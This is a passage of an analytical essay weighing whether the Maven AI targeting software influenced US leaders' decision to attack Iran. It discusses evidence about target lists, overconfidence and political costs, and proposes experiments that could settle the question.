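There is fairly good evidence that the standard for striking targets fell in Iran. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence because they were in a hurry to supply targets. People created this time pressure, though Maven may have made their demands seem achievable.

By July, Admiral Brad Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. A commander in that position can slow down, hit old targets again or accept new ones that are less important or less certain. Cooper's choice is not publicly known. Running out of targets is an old problem. O'Connor notes that General Curtis LeMay made similar remarks about Korea, as Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld later did about Afghanistan.

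It is harder to tell whether AI made the United States more willing to go to war. Steven Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor in November that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that wars like the one in Iran had then surprised them. If American leaders thought this way before the war, they resembled the overconfident leaders in the bargaining example, who reject a deal because they expect to win easily.

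The course of the war suggests that anyone who expected a quick victory was wrong. After US strikes on more than 13,000 targets, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with help from AI. The earlier failures are a reason for caution about blaming AI, because leaders were putting too much faith in bombing long before they had it. Feldstein's account is plausible, but he offers no evidence about what Trump and his advisers believed when they decided to attack.

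There is some evidence against the idea that a ready supply of targets tempted leaders into war. The United States had been preparing targets in Iran for years, so having a list was nothing new. In the last weeks before the attack, Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for more targets, which suggests that they needed more targets because war was already planned. But those leaders might have chosen a later date if they had not trusted the software to help fill the list in time.

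Trump may also have paid little attention to estimates of the war's consequences. New York Magazine's *Trump's Iran War Was Even More Reckless Than We Realized* keeps a growing list of warnings that it says the president ignored or dismissed. The magazine is openly critical of Trump, but if it is right, more accurate estimates might not have changed his decision to go to war.

The war damaged the administration politically even though the United States fought it mainly with aircraft and missiles. O'Connor reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance both acknowledged that it had probably contributed to their party's losses in the November midterm elections. Future leaders who remember this may expect more political damage from a war and be slower to attack, however capable their targeting software is.

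### What would show that AI changed the decision to attack

The best evidence would be the advice Trump received before the war. Suppose planners had told him in the autumn that a campaign would take three months to prepare, and he had rejected it. If they had returned in February to say that Maven had cut this to three weeks, and he had then agreed, AI would very likely have made the difference. But if he had decided before seeing any estimate that depended on AI, AI could hardly have influenced his decision. Public praise for Maven from the officials who run it doesn't help establish whether AI affected his decision.

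Researchers could also examine whether countries that acquire targeting software start more conflicts than similar countries that don't. But governments that expect a war are more likely to buy such software, so a correlation wouldn't prove that the software made them readier to fight. Few countries have used these systems long enough for a good comparison.

An experiment with people would be more practical. Researchers could give teams of serving officers and officials the same imaginary crisis and the same intelligence. Half the teams would have software that produces a target list within an hour, and the other half would wait a simulated week for their staff to prepare the same list. If the teams with the software attacked more often or gave up on negotiations sooner, this would be much better evidence than a game between two language models. The researchers should also ask each team beforehand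 how long it expects a war to last and how likely it is to win, to find out whether the software had made the team overconfident or only faster.
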